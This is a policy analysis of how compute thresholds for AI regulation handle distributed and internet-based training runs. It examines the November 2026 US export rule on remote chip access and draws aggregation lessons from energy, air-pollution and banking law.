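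The link has to be faster than the average data rate suggests, because the data has to arrive in a burst while the chips wait. The servers exchanging data at every step would have needed about 560 Gbit/s to keep the waiting to 5% of each step, a speed found only in data centres. INTELLECT-1 could work with much slower bursts. When all its servers were in the United States, the median exchange took 103 seconds (about 1.6 Gbit/s) and the chips were computing 96% of the time. When the servers were on three continents, the median exchange took 469 seconds (about 0.34 Gbit/s) and the chips were computing 83% of the time.

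The fastest connection between these servers was 4 Gbit/s, one twenty-fifth of the 100 Gbit/s threshold in the 2023 order. Under that test, 14 servers in different places would have counted as 14 separate clusters. The order would not have covered INTELLECT-1 anyway, because its 112 H100s had only about 1/900 of the required capacity. But a much larger model could also be trained over connections below the threshold. A model with a trillion parameters, exchanging 8-bit updates on the same schedule, would need an average of about 7 Gbit/s. Nobody has publicly shown that the method still works well at that size, but if it does, a test at 100 or 300 Gbit/s would not count the sites as one cluster.

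Lowering the speed in the test doesn't help, because any figure low enough to include INTELLECT-1's average traffic would also link any two offices with good broadband. Network speed can still separate clusters inside a building, but a rule for deciding whether distant sites belong together needs another criterion, such as whether they are working on the same model.

### Training runs over the internet

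The original DiLoCo experiments used models with up to 400 million parameters, and *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) extended the method to 1.1 billion. The table lists three larger runs. Tokens are the short pieces of text a model learns from, and the number of operations is the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Run | Report published | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Machines or participants |
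|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | December 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 servers at once |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 17 participants at once |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributors' machines |

INTELLECT-1 was a mediocre model for its size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, it scored 37.5%. Meta's 2023 LLaMA models, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, INTELLECT-1 did worse than both.

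*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) is better evidence that the method works. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could take part. Participants alternated between 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of exchanging updates. Compressing the updates by a factor of 146 reduced each participant's uploads to an average of about 12 Mbit/s, although downloading everyone else's took about 200 Mbit/s. The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, compared with 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on almost twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag it scored 80.6, compared with 84.3 for LLaMA-2-70B. In the same tests, Consilience, an unfinished 40-billion-parameter model from another internet project, scored 24.2 on MMLU, no better than guessing.

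Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are not controlled. Covenant-72B had newer training data, and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so the project matched a model that was almost three years old. The project was also less decentralised than its open membership suggests, because participants exchanged updates through one company's storage service (Cloudflare) and a validator decided whose contributions to include.

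*Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, which ran for 40 days mostly on consumer graphics cards. The developers could use these cards because they divided the model among the machines, so no participant had to hold a complete copy. The run had far more contributors than the other two but used less than half the compute of INTELLECT-1.

Google DeepMind (2026) has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, using links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. This matters for a counting rule because a company with some of the world's largest data centres now finds such links sufficient for a real, if modest, training run.

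All of these runs used far less compute than frontier models. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put the largest internet runs at about a thousandth of the compute of models such as xAI's Grok 4, and Covenant-72B doesn't change that ratio. If the largest frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4's release in July 2025, as Epoch AI says they had been doing, the leading models of October 2026 used roughly 7,000 to 8,000 times as much compute as the largest internet runs.

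Epoch AI also finds that internet runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, a rate at which they would catch up with the frontier in five and a half years. The runs in the table suggest slower growth. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 did about 16 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, the same rate as the frontier. The gap would not close at that rate, though two runs don't establish a trend.

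### Large sites on dedicated fibre

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "distributed" for training runs in which one company coordinates several distant sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, and "decentralised" only for community projects without a central coordinator. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

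Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger example, in which 4,800 km of dedicated fibre would connect 23 data centres near American power plants with 300 to 800 MW each to spare. Together the sites would draw 10 GW. They would use ordinary data parallelism and exchange gradients after every step, so their copies of the model would not diverge.

For the hypothetical model of 72 trillion parameters, each step would take about five seconds, and the exchange would have to finish within a quarter of a second to delay the run by no more than 5%. A signal can travel the whole length of the fibre in 24 milliseconds, so distance is not an obstacle. The links would have to carry about 6 million Gbit/s, thirty times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost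 of building the data centres.

A site threshold works better for this kind of distribution than for Covenant-72B. The smallest of the 23 data centres, at 300 MW, would have about three times the capacity that the 2023 order required, so an official would have all of them on the list. But the official would not know that they were working as one machine. This may hardly matter for a rule that only requires registration, but a rule that bans or licenses sites above some size would let the company avoid the limit by dividing the machine among 23 smaller sites.

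Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses for as long as they can get the power. Every long-distance link is another thing that can fail, each location needs its own permits, and a future training method might need faster communication than the fibre allows. Epoch AI expects them to prefer spreading out only above 10 gigawatts, and then over sites of hundreds of megawatts or more.

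### Inference and reinforcement learning

Inference (running a finished model) doesn't require communication between sites. Each copy of the model answers its own requests, so a hundred sites with one copy each can do as much work as one site with a hundred copies. A few chips may be enough to run a copy, so each site can be far below a threshold meant for training clusters. Barnett worries especially about models that can automate AI research, because they could speed up progress through inference alone.

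Reinforcement learning combines inference and training. The model makes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it usually takes more chip time than the training. The machines that generate attempts send them back and download new parameters from time to time. Epoch AI notes that these machines can often use a model two to five steps out of date, so they don't have to wait for the download.

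The largest public example of separate sites working together over the internet is Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines helped to improve a model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated attempts at problems used four times as much compute as the machines that did the training. An official who counted only the training cluster would have missed four fifths of the compute.

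Kryś and colleagues cite benchmark results in which INTELLECT-2 seems to perform worse than the model it started from, although they can't tell whether distributed training was the cause. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting.

### How far distribution weakens site thresholds

The case for expecting thresholds to erode rests on what is already technically possible. Rahman concludes that a developer could exceed existing training thresholds by spreading a run over many small sites, at a cost that rises with the size of the run. Kryś and colleagues add that low-communication methods make it easier to divide a run among several cloud providers. Barnett lists distributed training among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and classes it as difficult to reverse.

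There may also be enough hardware. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Kryś and colleagues warn against treating such a figure as AI training capacity, because the workloads are very different. Epoch AI also compares Bitcoin, whose mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a gigawatt AI data centre. That shows how much people will spend on a shared network when they profit from it, but it is little evidence of whether training a model would be as profitable.

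The reason to expect training to stay concentrated in large data centres is economic. Low-communication training lets a developer spread its chips across sites, but Kryś and colleagues point out that it doesn't reduce the number needed. Large companies can adopt any improvement that the community projects invent, and they can afford data centres where slow connections don't hold up the chips. Epoch AI therefore expects smaller companies to remain the ones that train over the internet, and doubts that such training will reach the frontier this decade. Barnett, despite his concern, agrees that relatively few large data centres currently hold most of the world's AI computing power. But even the largest had about 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than 2% of the total that Epoch AI counted.

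The economic case is convincing for a rule aimed at the most advanced models, because companies at the frontier have strong reasons to use large sites, and when they do spread a run, the parts are still large enough to count. The case is much less convincing for a rule with a fixed limit on training, because an internet project can cross that limit without getting closer to the frontier. Covenant-72B already used about half of the 10²⁴ operations above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training, and about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If the largest internet runs grow fivefold a year from there, they will reach the EU's threshold in early 2028, or in spring 2027 if they grow twentyfold a year.

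A very low site threshold would still cover some of these projects. A single INTELLECT-1 server, with eight H100s, would have fallen below the treaty draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but every participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200s, which is enough to exceed it. The sites in all these projects, even added together, would have fallen below the American threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second.

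## Adding up linked and neighbouring sites

If separate sites can train a model together, a threshold on single sites also needs an aggregation rule, with a test for which sites to count together. The American export rule of November 2026 adds up data centres that operate together. Older American laws on small power plants and air pollution add up neighbouring sites with the same owner. Disputes since 1980 have shown where the tests in these older laws fail.

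### The licence rule for remote access

Section 744.24 of the US Export Administration Regulations took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, or about 760 H100s. Being aware of a high probability that the chips are going to such a data centre counts as knowing, according to the National Law Review. The companies covered are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

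The threshold applies to access, so a data centre with 100,000 H100s needs no licence under this section if restricted companies use only 500 of them, but a data centre with 2,000 H100s needs a licence if they use 800.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule also covers indirect access, where computing is supplied to an unrestricted customer that trains a model for a restricted company, takes part in the training, or provides a model to that company. A data centre can also come under the rule without buying any chips, because the Bureau of Industry and Security treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer, so whoever holds the chips at that point needs a licence. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, is exempt if the supplier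 reports the arrangement.

Data centres that were already supplying a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that applying by that date is not enough. The bureau does not define "significant" for this purpose, but WilmerHale infers in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that it means the same 12 million TPP.

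The rule is already binding, and the public has 60 days to comment on it. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the deadline as 18 January 2027, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 January. The sixtieth day is the 18th, a federal holiday, which probably explains the later date.

The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale points out that the bureau used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. The bureau also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to such services, but Congress has not passed it. A court might conclude that the bureau needed that law before issuing the rule.

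### Why this is not a register

The bureau learns about a data centre under section 744.24 mainly when someone applies for a licence or reports a recommender system. Neither happens for a huge data centre with no restricted customers. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported, according to the National Law Review. The bureau therefore doesn't learn about most of the sites that a treaty inspector would want to find.

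Another part of the rule comes closer to creating a register. Sending chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Suppliers must report the parties, destination, product, quantity and TPP for these exempt shipments every month, according to a further article in the National Law Review (2026). The reports would show how many chips American companies are sending to Malaysia, but an official would still have to work out which buildings the chips ended up in and whether they later moved.

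### Four sites of 250 H100s

Suppose that an operator has four data centres in different cities outside the United States, with 1,000 H100s in each. A Chinese company rents 250 H100s at every site. At 15,832 TPP per chip, its access depends on how many of the sites count as linked:

| Sites linked | H100s rented | Aggregate TPP | Above 12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 at each | 3.96 million at each | No |
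| Two | 500 | 7.92 million | No |
| Three | 750 | 11.87 million | No |
| All four | 1,000 | 15.83 million | Yes |

Eight more chips would put the three linked sites over the threshold, so whether the operator needs a licence for any of the sites depends on whether the fourth is counted with them. If the operator connects the fourth site a year after the chips arrive, the connection could count as a change of use and mean the operator needs a licence, even though no chips have moved and the customer has rented nothing more.

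The result changes if each data centre holds only the 250 chips that the Chinese company rents. An older provision, section 744.23, requires a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with its headquarters in one of the restricted countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the bureau's view that this covers data centres where such a company uses more than half of the computing. Each of the four small sites would then need a licence, even if their chips were not counted together. The definition of linked sites matters most for large data centres in which restricted companies are minority customers.

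### Sharing, balancing and replicating

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes linked data centers as facilities whose physical or digital networks let them operate together "by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data". The bureau expressly includes digital links, so two sites without a dedicated cable between them can count as linked if they operate together over an ordinary internet connection.

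Law firms differ, at least in their wording, on whether all three activities must be present. Morrison Foerster also join them with "and", but Katten write "or", and WilmerHale mention only shared resources and workloads. All three firms include the phrase "as a unified whole".

If all three are necessary, the definition could miss low-communication training, the kind of training that makes linked sites a concern. Sites training this way exchange updates, which is arguably a way of replicating data and sharing resources. But each site trains on its own data, and no software needs to move work from a busy site to an idle one. An operator could argue that such sites do not balance workloads and so are not linked, even while they are training one model.

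If any one activity is enough to link two sites, the definition covers far too much. Companies commonly back up their files to a second data centre, which counts as replicating data, so two sites with nothing else in common would be linked.

The phrase "as a unified whole" suggests a better reading, in which the sites must operate as one and the three activities are typical ways of doing so. Legal 500 and Holland & Knight seem to read it this way, since both describe a pool of resources. Under this reading, sites that train a model together would be counted together, but sites linked only by backups would not. Still, an operator that faces penalties for guessing wrong can't rely on a law firm's paraphrase, and Morrison Foerster lists the aggregation rule as a point companies should consider commenting on. The bureau could remove most of the doubt by stating that joint work on one model is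 enough for sites to be counted together and that storing backups is not.

The definition also leaves unclear how to count sites that form a chain. If site A shares work with site B, and B with C, but A never shares work with C, the operator might have one group of three or two overlapping pairs. The 2023 reporting order settled this point with the word "transitively", but none of the law firms mention an equivalent in this definition.

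### Ordinary cloud regions

Large cloud companies divide their services into regions. A region usually consists of several zones, far enough apart that a fire or power failure at one doesn't stop the others. Each zone has one or more data centres, and private fibre connects the zones. The company's software spreads customers' requests among the zones, and many of its storage services keep copies of data in more than one. A typical region therefore shares resources, balances workloads and replicates data, and would qualify as a group of linked data centres even on the strictest reading.

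A customer renting AI chips to train a large model, however, usually reserves them close together on one fast network. Suppose a Chinese company reserves 400 H100s in one zone and 400 in another and never uses them together. If the test applies to the facilities, the two zones count as linked and the company has access to 800 H100s, or 12.7 million TPP, which is above the threshold. If the test applies to the rented chips, the company has two separate groups of 6.3 million TPP each, and the operator needs no licence. The definition refers to facilities, so the first reading is safer for the operator.

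It is harder to tell whether two cloud regions on different continents are linked. Cloud companies generally keep regions independent so that a fault doesn't spread, but they let customers copy files between regions or direct users to the nearest one. The answer may therefore depend on which features customers have switched on. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. This would make the count easier, but it would not necessarily unlink the facilities. It is also unsettled whether the operator must combine the access of separate restricted customers.

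### A connected group of 50 megawatts

H.R. 9183, a 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, sets a 50 MW threshold that can apply to a "connected group" of sites. That is enough power for about 50,000 H100s, roughly 66 times the number in the export rule. Four connected 12 MW sites would total 48 MW and stay below the threshold, but a fifth would put the group over it.

A drafter could define "connected" data centres as those that draw power from the same substation, exchange data over a private network, or belong to the same company. An electricity regulator would care about the first kind of connection, and a regulator of AI training about the second. Putting the word "connected" next to a figure in megawatts makes the ambiguity worse, because it suggests the electrical grid. Like every bill of the 119th Congress, H.R. 9183 lapses on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

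### One mile and ten miles

American energy law has used a distance test since 1980. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 requires utilities to buy electricity from small power producers, many of which now run wind or solar farms. A producer qualifies only if its capacity, "together with any other facilities located at the same site", is at most 80 MW. Under the act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides what counts as a site.

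FERC originally added plants together if they were within a mile of each other, used the same energy source and had the same owner or affiliated owners. Utilities complained that developers were dividing large projects into pieces just over a mile apart. In 2012 a group of Wyoming residents, the Northern Laramie Range Alliance, argued that two wind farms were really one project, but FERC applied the one-mile rule and refused to consider other evidence.

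Idaho had a similar dispute over a published electricity price that only smaller projects could claim. Developers split big wind farms into units that each stayed within the 10 MW limit on average output. In 2011 the state's utility commission responded by cutting the limit for wind and solar to 100 kW. This stopped the splitting, but it also took the published price away from wind and solar projects that really were small. A compute regulator without a good aggregation rule could end up making the same choice.

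FERC replaced the one-mile rule in Order 872, which it issued in July 2020. Affiliated plants with the same energy source now fall into three zones:

- At one mile or less, they are at the same site, and the owner cannot dispute it.
- At more than one mile but less than ten, FERC presumes that they are at separate sites, but an opponent can present evidence that they are not.
- At ten miles or more, they are at separate sites, and nobody can dispute it.

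FERC measures the distance between the nearest pieces of generating equipment, which avoids arguments about property lines. For the middle zone, the order lists examples of relevant physical evidence, such as shared control systems, transformers, access roads or grid connections. It also lists examples of business evidence, such as common financing, a common operator, or construction by the same company within 12 months.

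FERC also measures from the plant that is seeking to qualify, so plants do not form chains. Suppose one company has three 30 MW solar farms in a straight line, each 0.8 miles from the next. The middle farm is within a mile of both others, so its total is 90 MW and it doesn't qualify. Each outer farm is within a mile of only the middle one, so its total is 60 MW and it qualifies unless someone shows that the farm 1.6 miles away is part of the same site. Under the transitive test of the 2023 reporting order, all three would have had the same total.

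The solar industry and environmental groups challenged Order 872 in court. In *Solar Energy Industries Association v. FERC* (2023), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the new site test. It also found that FERC should have assessed the order's environmental effects, but left the order in force.

The three zones make small differences in distance matter less around one mile, because a plant at 1.1 miles can now lose its separate status. The sharp line at ten miles remains. It does less damage in energy than it would in computing, because wind and solar developers need suitable land and a nearby grid connection, and building ten miles away can be expensive. A data signal crosses ten miles of fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and Nvidia has tested training across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

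### Common control, adjacency and industry

The US Clean Air Act imposes stricter requirements on major sources of pollution. For many permits, a source is major if it can emit 100 tons or more of a pollutant a year. Since 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has counted chimneys, boilers and other equipment as one source if they belong to the same industrial grouping, are on contiguous or adjacent properties, and are under common control.

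The industrial grouping comes from the first two digits of an old government classification of businesses. It separates a mine from a factory next door, but it would be nearly useless for computing. Data processing belongs to major group 73, business services, along with advertising agencies. A university's cluster would normally go under education and a bank's under banking, although all three might hold the same chips. A rule for compute would need its own way of grouping equipment, such as by whether it contains AI chips.

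The longest dispute was over the meaning of "adjacent". In 1980 the EPA considered asking whether activities depended on one another, but rejected the idea because it would require too many detailed investigations. Over the following decades, its officials asked that question anyway when they interpreted the word. In a 1997 letter about a minerals company in Utah, they treated a plant and a pumping station more than 20 miles apart as one source because a dedicated channel connected them.

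Summit Petroleum owned a gas-processing plant in Michigan and about 100 wells, spread over 43 square miles, that supplied it by pipeline. The plant's potential emissions were just under 100 tons a year, so adding even a few wells would make it a major source. The EPA decided that the plant and the wells were adjacent because they worked together. In *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. EPA* (2012), the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit disagreed, holding that "adjacent" refers to physical closeness. The ruling came more than seven years after Summit first asked the agency for a decision.

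The EPA then tried to apply the ruling only in the states under that court. In 2014 another appeals court struck this down because it conflicted with the agency's own rules on treating regions consistently. In 2016 the EPA defined onshore oil and gas equipment as adjacent if it is on the same site, or on sites within a quarter of a mile of each other that share equipment. In 2019 it stated that only physical proximity counts for other industries.

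The EPA also had to clarify what control means when neighbouring companies depend on each other. In a 2018 letter about a Pennsylvania landfill and a separate company that processed its gas, it narrowed the test to the power to make decisions that affect compliance with air-pollution requirements. A long contract or a dependent business was no longer enough to establish control. This approach suits computing well. For a rule on training, the important decision is what to run on the chips. In a colocation building, the tenant makes that decision, even though the operator controls the electricity and access to the building.

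### Four tests for computing

The table below applies four separate tests to six cases. The distance test adds up sites within ten miles of each other, and the connection test adds up sites joined by a dedicated data link. The joint-operation test adds up sites that work together on the same task or divide the same work between them. The control test adds up sites if one company decides what their chips run.

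| Case | Distance | Physical connection | Joint operation | Common control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four halls of one company on one campus, training one model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rival tenants in one building, with separate networks | Yes | No | No | No |
| One company's cloud region, with zones 30 km apart | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Epoch AI's proposed 23 data centres on 4,800 km of fibre, run by one company | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
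| The participants in Covenant-72B | No | No | Yes | No |
| Fifty distant sites of one company, each running its own copy of a model for separate users | No | No | No | Yes |

Grouping sites by distance works worst. It combines the unrelated rival tenants and misses every case in which the sites are far apart. Its advantage is that an official who has the addresses needs only a map. It could still help decide which sites to look at first, since neighbouring halls of the same company are likely to share a network.

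A physical connection is harder to prove. Inside a building, an inspector can follow the cables and check the equipment at each end. Between cities, the official needs the operator's network plans or fibre contracts, which show how much the link can carry but not what the sites use it for. The test misses Covenant-72B because its participants used ordinary internet connections, which nearly every data centre has.

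Joint operation comes closest to what a rule on training is meant to capture, and in the table it misses only the fifty separate copies. That is the right result for a rule on training, but a rule on the total use of finished models should count them. The main difficulty is getting evidence, because the operator or its customers hold the records of which jobs ran where. Whether sites count as jointly operated may also change from week to week, since four sites can train one model in March and serve unrelated customers in April. A rule that counts only actual joint work would therefore need to specify a period over which to look for it. Counting sites that are able to work together avoids this problem, but the rule's drafters would then have to explain why two sites with good internet connections don't qualify.

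Regulators can often establish common control from company registers and contracts, which they already use for other purposes. This takes more work when owners are in several countries or when a contract gives one company the use of another's chips. A common-control test also adds together sites that have no technical relation, such as a company's training cluster and its payroll servers, unless the rule first limits the count to AI chips. It misses projects like Covenant-72B, whose participants are independent of one another.

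For most large operators, a test requiring both common control and a dedicated link would identify the right groups of sites without undue burden. It would cover the campus, the cloud region and the 23 data centres, and leave out the rival tenants. Covering Covenant-72B would require a separate duty on whoever coordinates a joint training run, because no test based on ownership or cables would identify it. Drafters could use joint operation as evidence in disputed cases, much as FERC uses shared transformers and financing for facilities between one and ten miles apart.

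They should not copy FERC's burden of proof, however. FERC treats plants in its middle zone as separate unless an opponent can show otherwise. At least some of the evidence about plants, such as roads and grid connections, is visible from outside, but almost nothing about a shared training run is visible that way. A company that controls several sites with dedicated links between them has the records to show whether they work separately, so a rule for compute should presume that the sites belong together unless the company proves otherwise.

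## Adding up by owner, customer and period

A company can control a lot of computing power even if none of its sites are close together or linked. Suppose a developer owns 600 H100s in Ireland, rents 300 from each of two unrelated cloud companies in Asia, and will install another 600 in Canada next year. No site has more than 600 chips and no dedicated cable connects any of them, so tests based on distance or network links would count each site separately. The developer will still have 1,800 H100s next year, and low-communication training could let it use them all on one model. To find that total, an official has to add up the chips the company owns and rents, including those it bought in different years.

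### A yearly allowance for each buyer

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with several exceptions, including one for small purchases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) would have let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, in a calendar year without a licence. The bureau explained in the Federal Register that such quantities were well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models.

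The limit applied to each buyer, so if ten exporters each shipped chips to the same company, all ten shipments counted towards its 26.9 million TPP. But the two official texts differ on who the buyer was. The regulation defined it as the ultimate parent that owned the chips, while the explanatory notice mentioned only the entity that owned them. If three subsidiaries of one group had each bought 600 H100s in a year, each would have received 9.5 million TPP, well below the limit, but their combined 28.5 million would have exceeded it. The regulation is the binding text, so the group would have needed a licence.

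A buyer headquartered in the United States or one of 18 other listed places, mostly close allies, could instead count the chips against the allowance of the company that would operate them. This suited arrangements in which an investor owns the hardware and someone else decides what runs on it.

The bureau relied heavily on buyers to keep the count. The exporter had to obtain a signed statement that the buyer had not yet received 26.9 million TPP, and send the bureau a copy within 30 days of the export. The prescribed wording included the type of chip but not the quantity. The bureau would have learned of quantities mainly from advance notices of large shipments, starting at 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s), and from buyers reporting that they had used up their allowance.

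A calendar-year limit resets every January, so deliveries in December and January would have counted toward separate allowances even if they were for the same cluster. The limit also applied to purchases rather than total holdings, so a buyer that used its full allowance every year from 2025 to 2027 would have ended up with about 5,100 H100s.

For larger companies that passed a security review, the same rule limited holdings instead. A company approved under the national scheme could have had 633 million TPP installed in a country at the start of 2025 (about 40,000 H100s), rising to 5,064 million in 2027 (about 320,000). Broken or sold chips no longer counted. A company cannot get around a limit on holdings by waiting for a new year. But officials must know what is installed to enforce such a limit, whereas they need only sales records to enforce a limit on purchases.

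The bureau never enforced any of this, and Holland & Knight confirm that the November 2026 rule removed the exception for small purchases. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the new threshold of 12 million TPP is less than half the old allowance. The two figures measure different things, though. Under the old allowance, a company could have bought 1,700 chips in 2025 and another 1,700 in 2026, and used them all together. The new threshold applies to the chips a restricted company can use, no matter who owns them or when the owner bought them.

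### Ultimate parents and indirect access

Under the November rule, a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese, because the licence requirement depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. Renting through an intermediary doesn't change this.

The checks that a chip seller must obtain from a data centre are broader than the licence requirement. They must cover any direct or indirect ownership or control of the data centre's customers by people or companies in the restricted countries. According to the National Law Review, this is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

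A check can therefore reveal Chinese ownership without settling whether the rule applies. Suppose two Chinese companies each own 30% of a cloud customer headquartered in Singapore, and local investors own the other 40%. The customer is mostly Chinese-owned, but no single company owns more than half of it, so it may not have an ultimate parent. The data centre would have to report the ownership to its chip supplier, and the supplier would have to decide whether the rule applies.

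Tracing indirect access also requires information beyond what company registers contain. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators may have to amend their contracts to find out what their customers do for their own customers.

### Two customers with 400 H100s each

Suppose two Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same data centre outside the United States. Each has access to 400 × 15,832 = 6.3 million TPP, about half the threshold. Their combined total is 12.7 million, which is above it. Whether the operator needs a licence depends on whether it has to add the two amounts together, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer consider the rule unclear on this.

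The wording gives some support both to counting each customer separately and to counting them together. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power for "an entity" from a restricted country, which suggests a separate count for each customer. Law firms' summaries of the section itself vary between "a company" and "companies", and the plural could mean all such customers together. Katten advises operators to track the computing allocated to each "customer group". Under this intermediate reading, companies with the same parent share one total.

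The table applies the three readings to five cases. A total above 12 million TPP means that the operator needs a licence.

| Restricted customers | Each company | Each corporate group | All restricted customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated companies, 400 H100s each | 6.3 million | 6.3 million | **12.7 million** |
| Two subsidiaries of one parent, 400 each | 6.3 million | **12.7 million** | **12.7 million** |
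| Twenty unrelated companies, 40 each | 0.6 million | 0.6 million | **12.7 million** |
| Ten unrelated companies, 750 each | 11.9 million | 11.9 million | **118.7 million** |
| One company, 400 in each of two unlinked data centres | 6.3 million at each | 6.3 million at each | 6.3 million at each |

Counting each company separately is hard to defend because a group could increase its allowance by registering another subsidiary, which would undermine the bureau's decision to look at ultimate parents.

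The choice between the other two readings depends on what the bureau wants to prevent. If it wants to stop a Chinese developer from training an advanced model, it should count by group, since unrelated competitors rarely pool their chips. If it wants to limit the total computing power that Chinese companies obtain abroad, it has reason to add all customers together, since ten customers with 750 H100s each would together be a concern. But that would also require a licence for a data centre with twenty small customers, even if none of them could train anything near the frontier. And if the nineteenth customer's order took the total over the threshold, it could put the eighteen earlier contracts at risk.

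The bureau could avoid most of these problems by counting each corporate group separately and combining groups only if the operator knows, or has good reason to believe, that they are working together. Until the bureau does this, a cautious operator has to count all its restricted customers together.

None of the readings covers the last row, in which one company rents from two unlinked data centres. The threshold applies to what a single data centre or a linked group provides, so the company's 800 H100s are never counted together.

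### What American banks add together

US banking law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under section 1010.311 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank must report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Under section 1010.313, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count as the same bank. Cash paid in and cash taken out have separate totals.

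If a customer deposits $6,000 at one branch of a bank in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, the bank must count them as a single deposit of $11,000 and report it. The same applies if an employee makes the second deposit on the customer's behalf. If the customer makes the second deposit at a different bank or on the next day, neither deposit triggers a report.

Congress addressed deliberate use of this gap by creating a separate offence called structuring, which means arranging transactions for the purpose of evading the report (31 U.S.C. § 5324). The offence can span several banks and several days, even if no bank's total for any day exceeds $10,000. It requires the purpose of evasion, so a shopkeeper who deposits $8,000 every evening because that is what the shop took in does not commit it.

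In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year, but prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant knew about the reporting duty and meant to avoid it.

The offence has also caused trouble for people who had no crime to hide. The Internal Revenue Service seized money from small businesses because their pattern of deposits just below $10,000 looked suspicious. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported in 2017 that most of the money in the cases it had sampled came from legal sources. In 2019 Congress limited the service's power to make such seizures to money that came from an illegal source or was structured to conceal another crime.

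The American arrangement is attractive for computing because it keeps the daily count simple. The bank adds up only what it can see, and a separate law covers customers who split their transactions to avoid the count. However, outlawing structuring doesn't reveal when it has happened. Banks report suspicious activity even when the cash involved is below $10,000, but they look for patterns in accounts that last for years. A cloud provider may have little history to examine, because a customer may rent chips for two months and never return.

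### How long to keep adding

A business day is much too short a period for computing, where a single training run can last months. The 12 million TPP threshold doesn't need a period because it measures how much computing power a customer can use at once. The law firms describe it as having no minimum duration. A restricted company would therefore exceed it by using 2,000 H100s for one day, but not by using 700 H100s for a year, which would provide 128 times as much computing. At half speed, 700 H100s perform about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, slightly more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

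A rule about training could add up chip-days instead, where one chip-day is one H100 rented for one day. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, which take about 23,400 chip-days at half of an H100's peak speed. A customer with 400 H100s would need about 58 days, so no calendar month would contain much more than half of the run. A rolling period can cover the whole run, because the provider adds up the last 90 or 180 days each time it checks.

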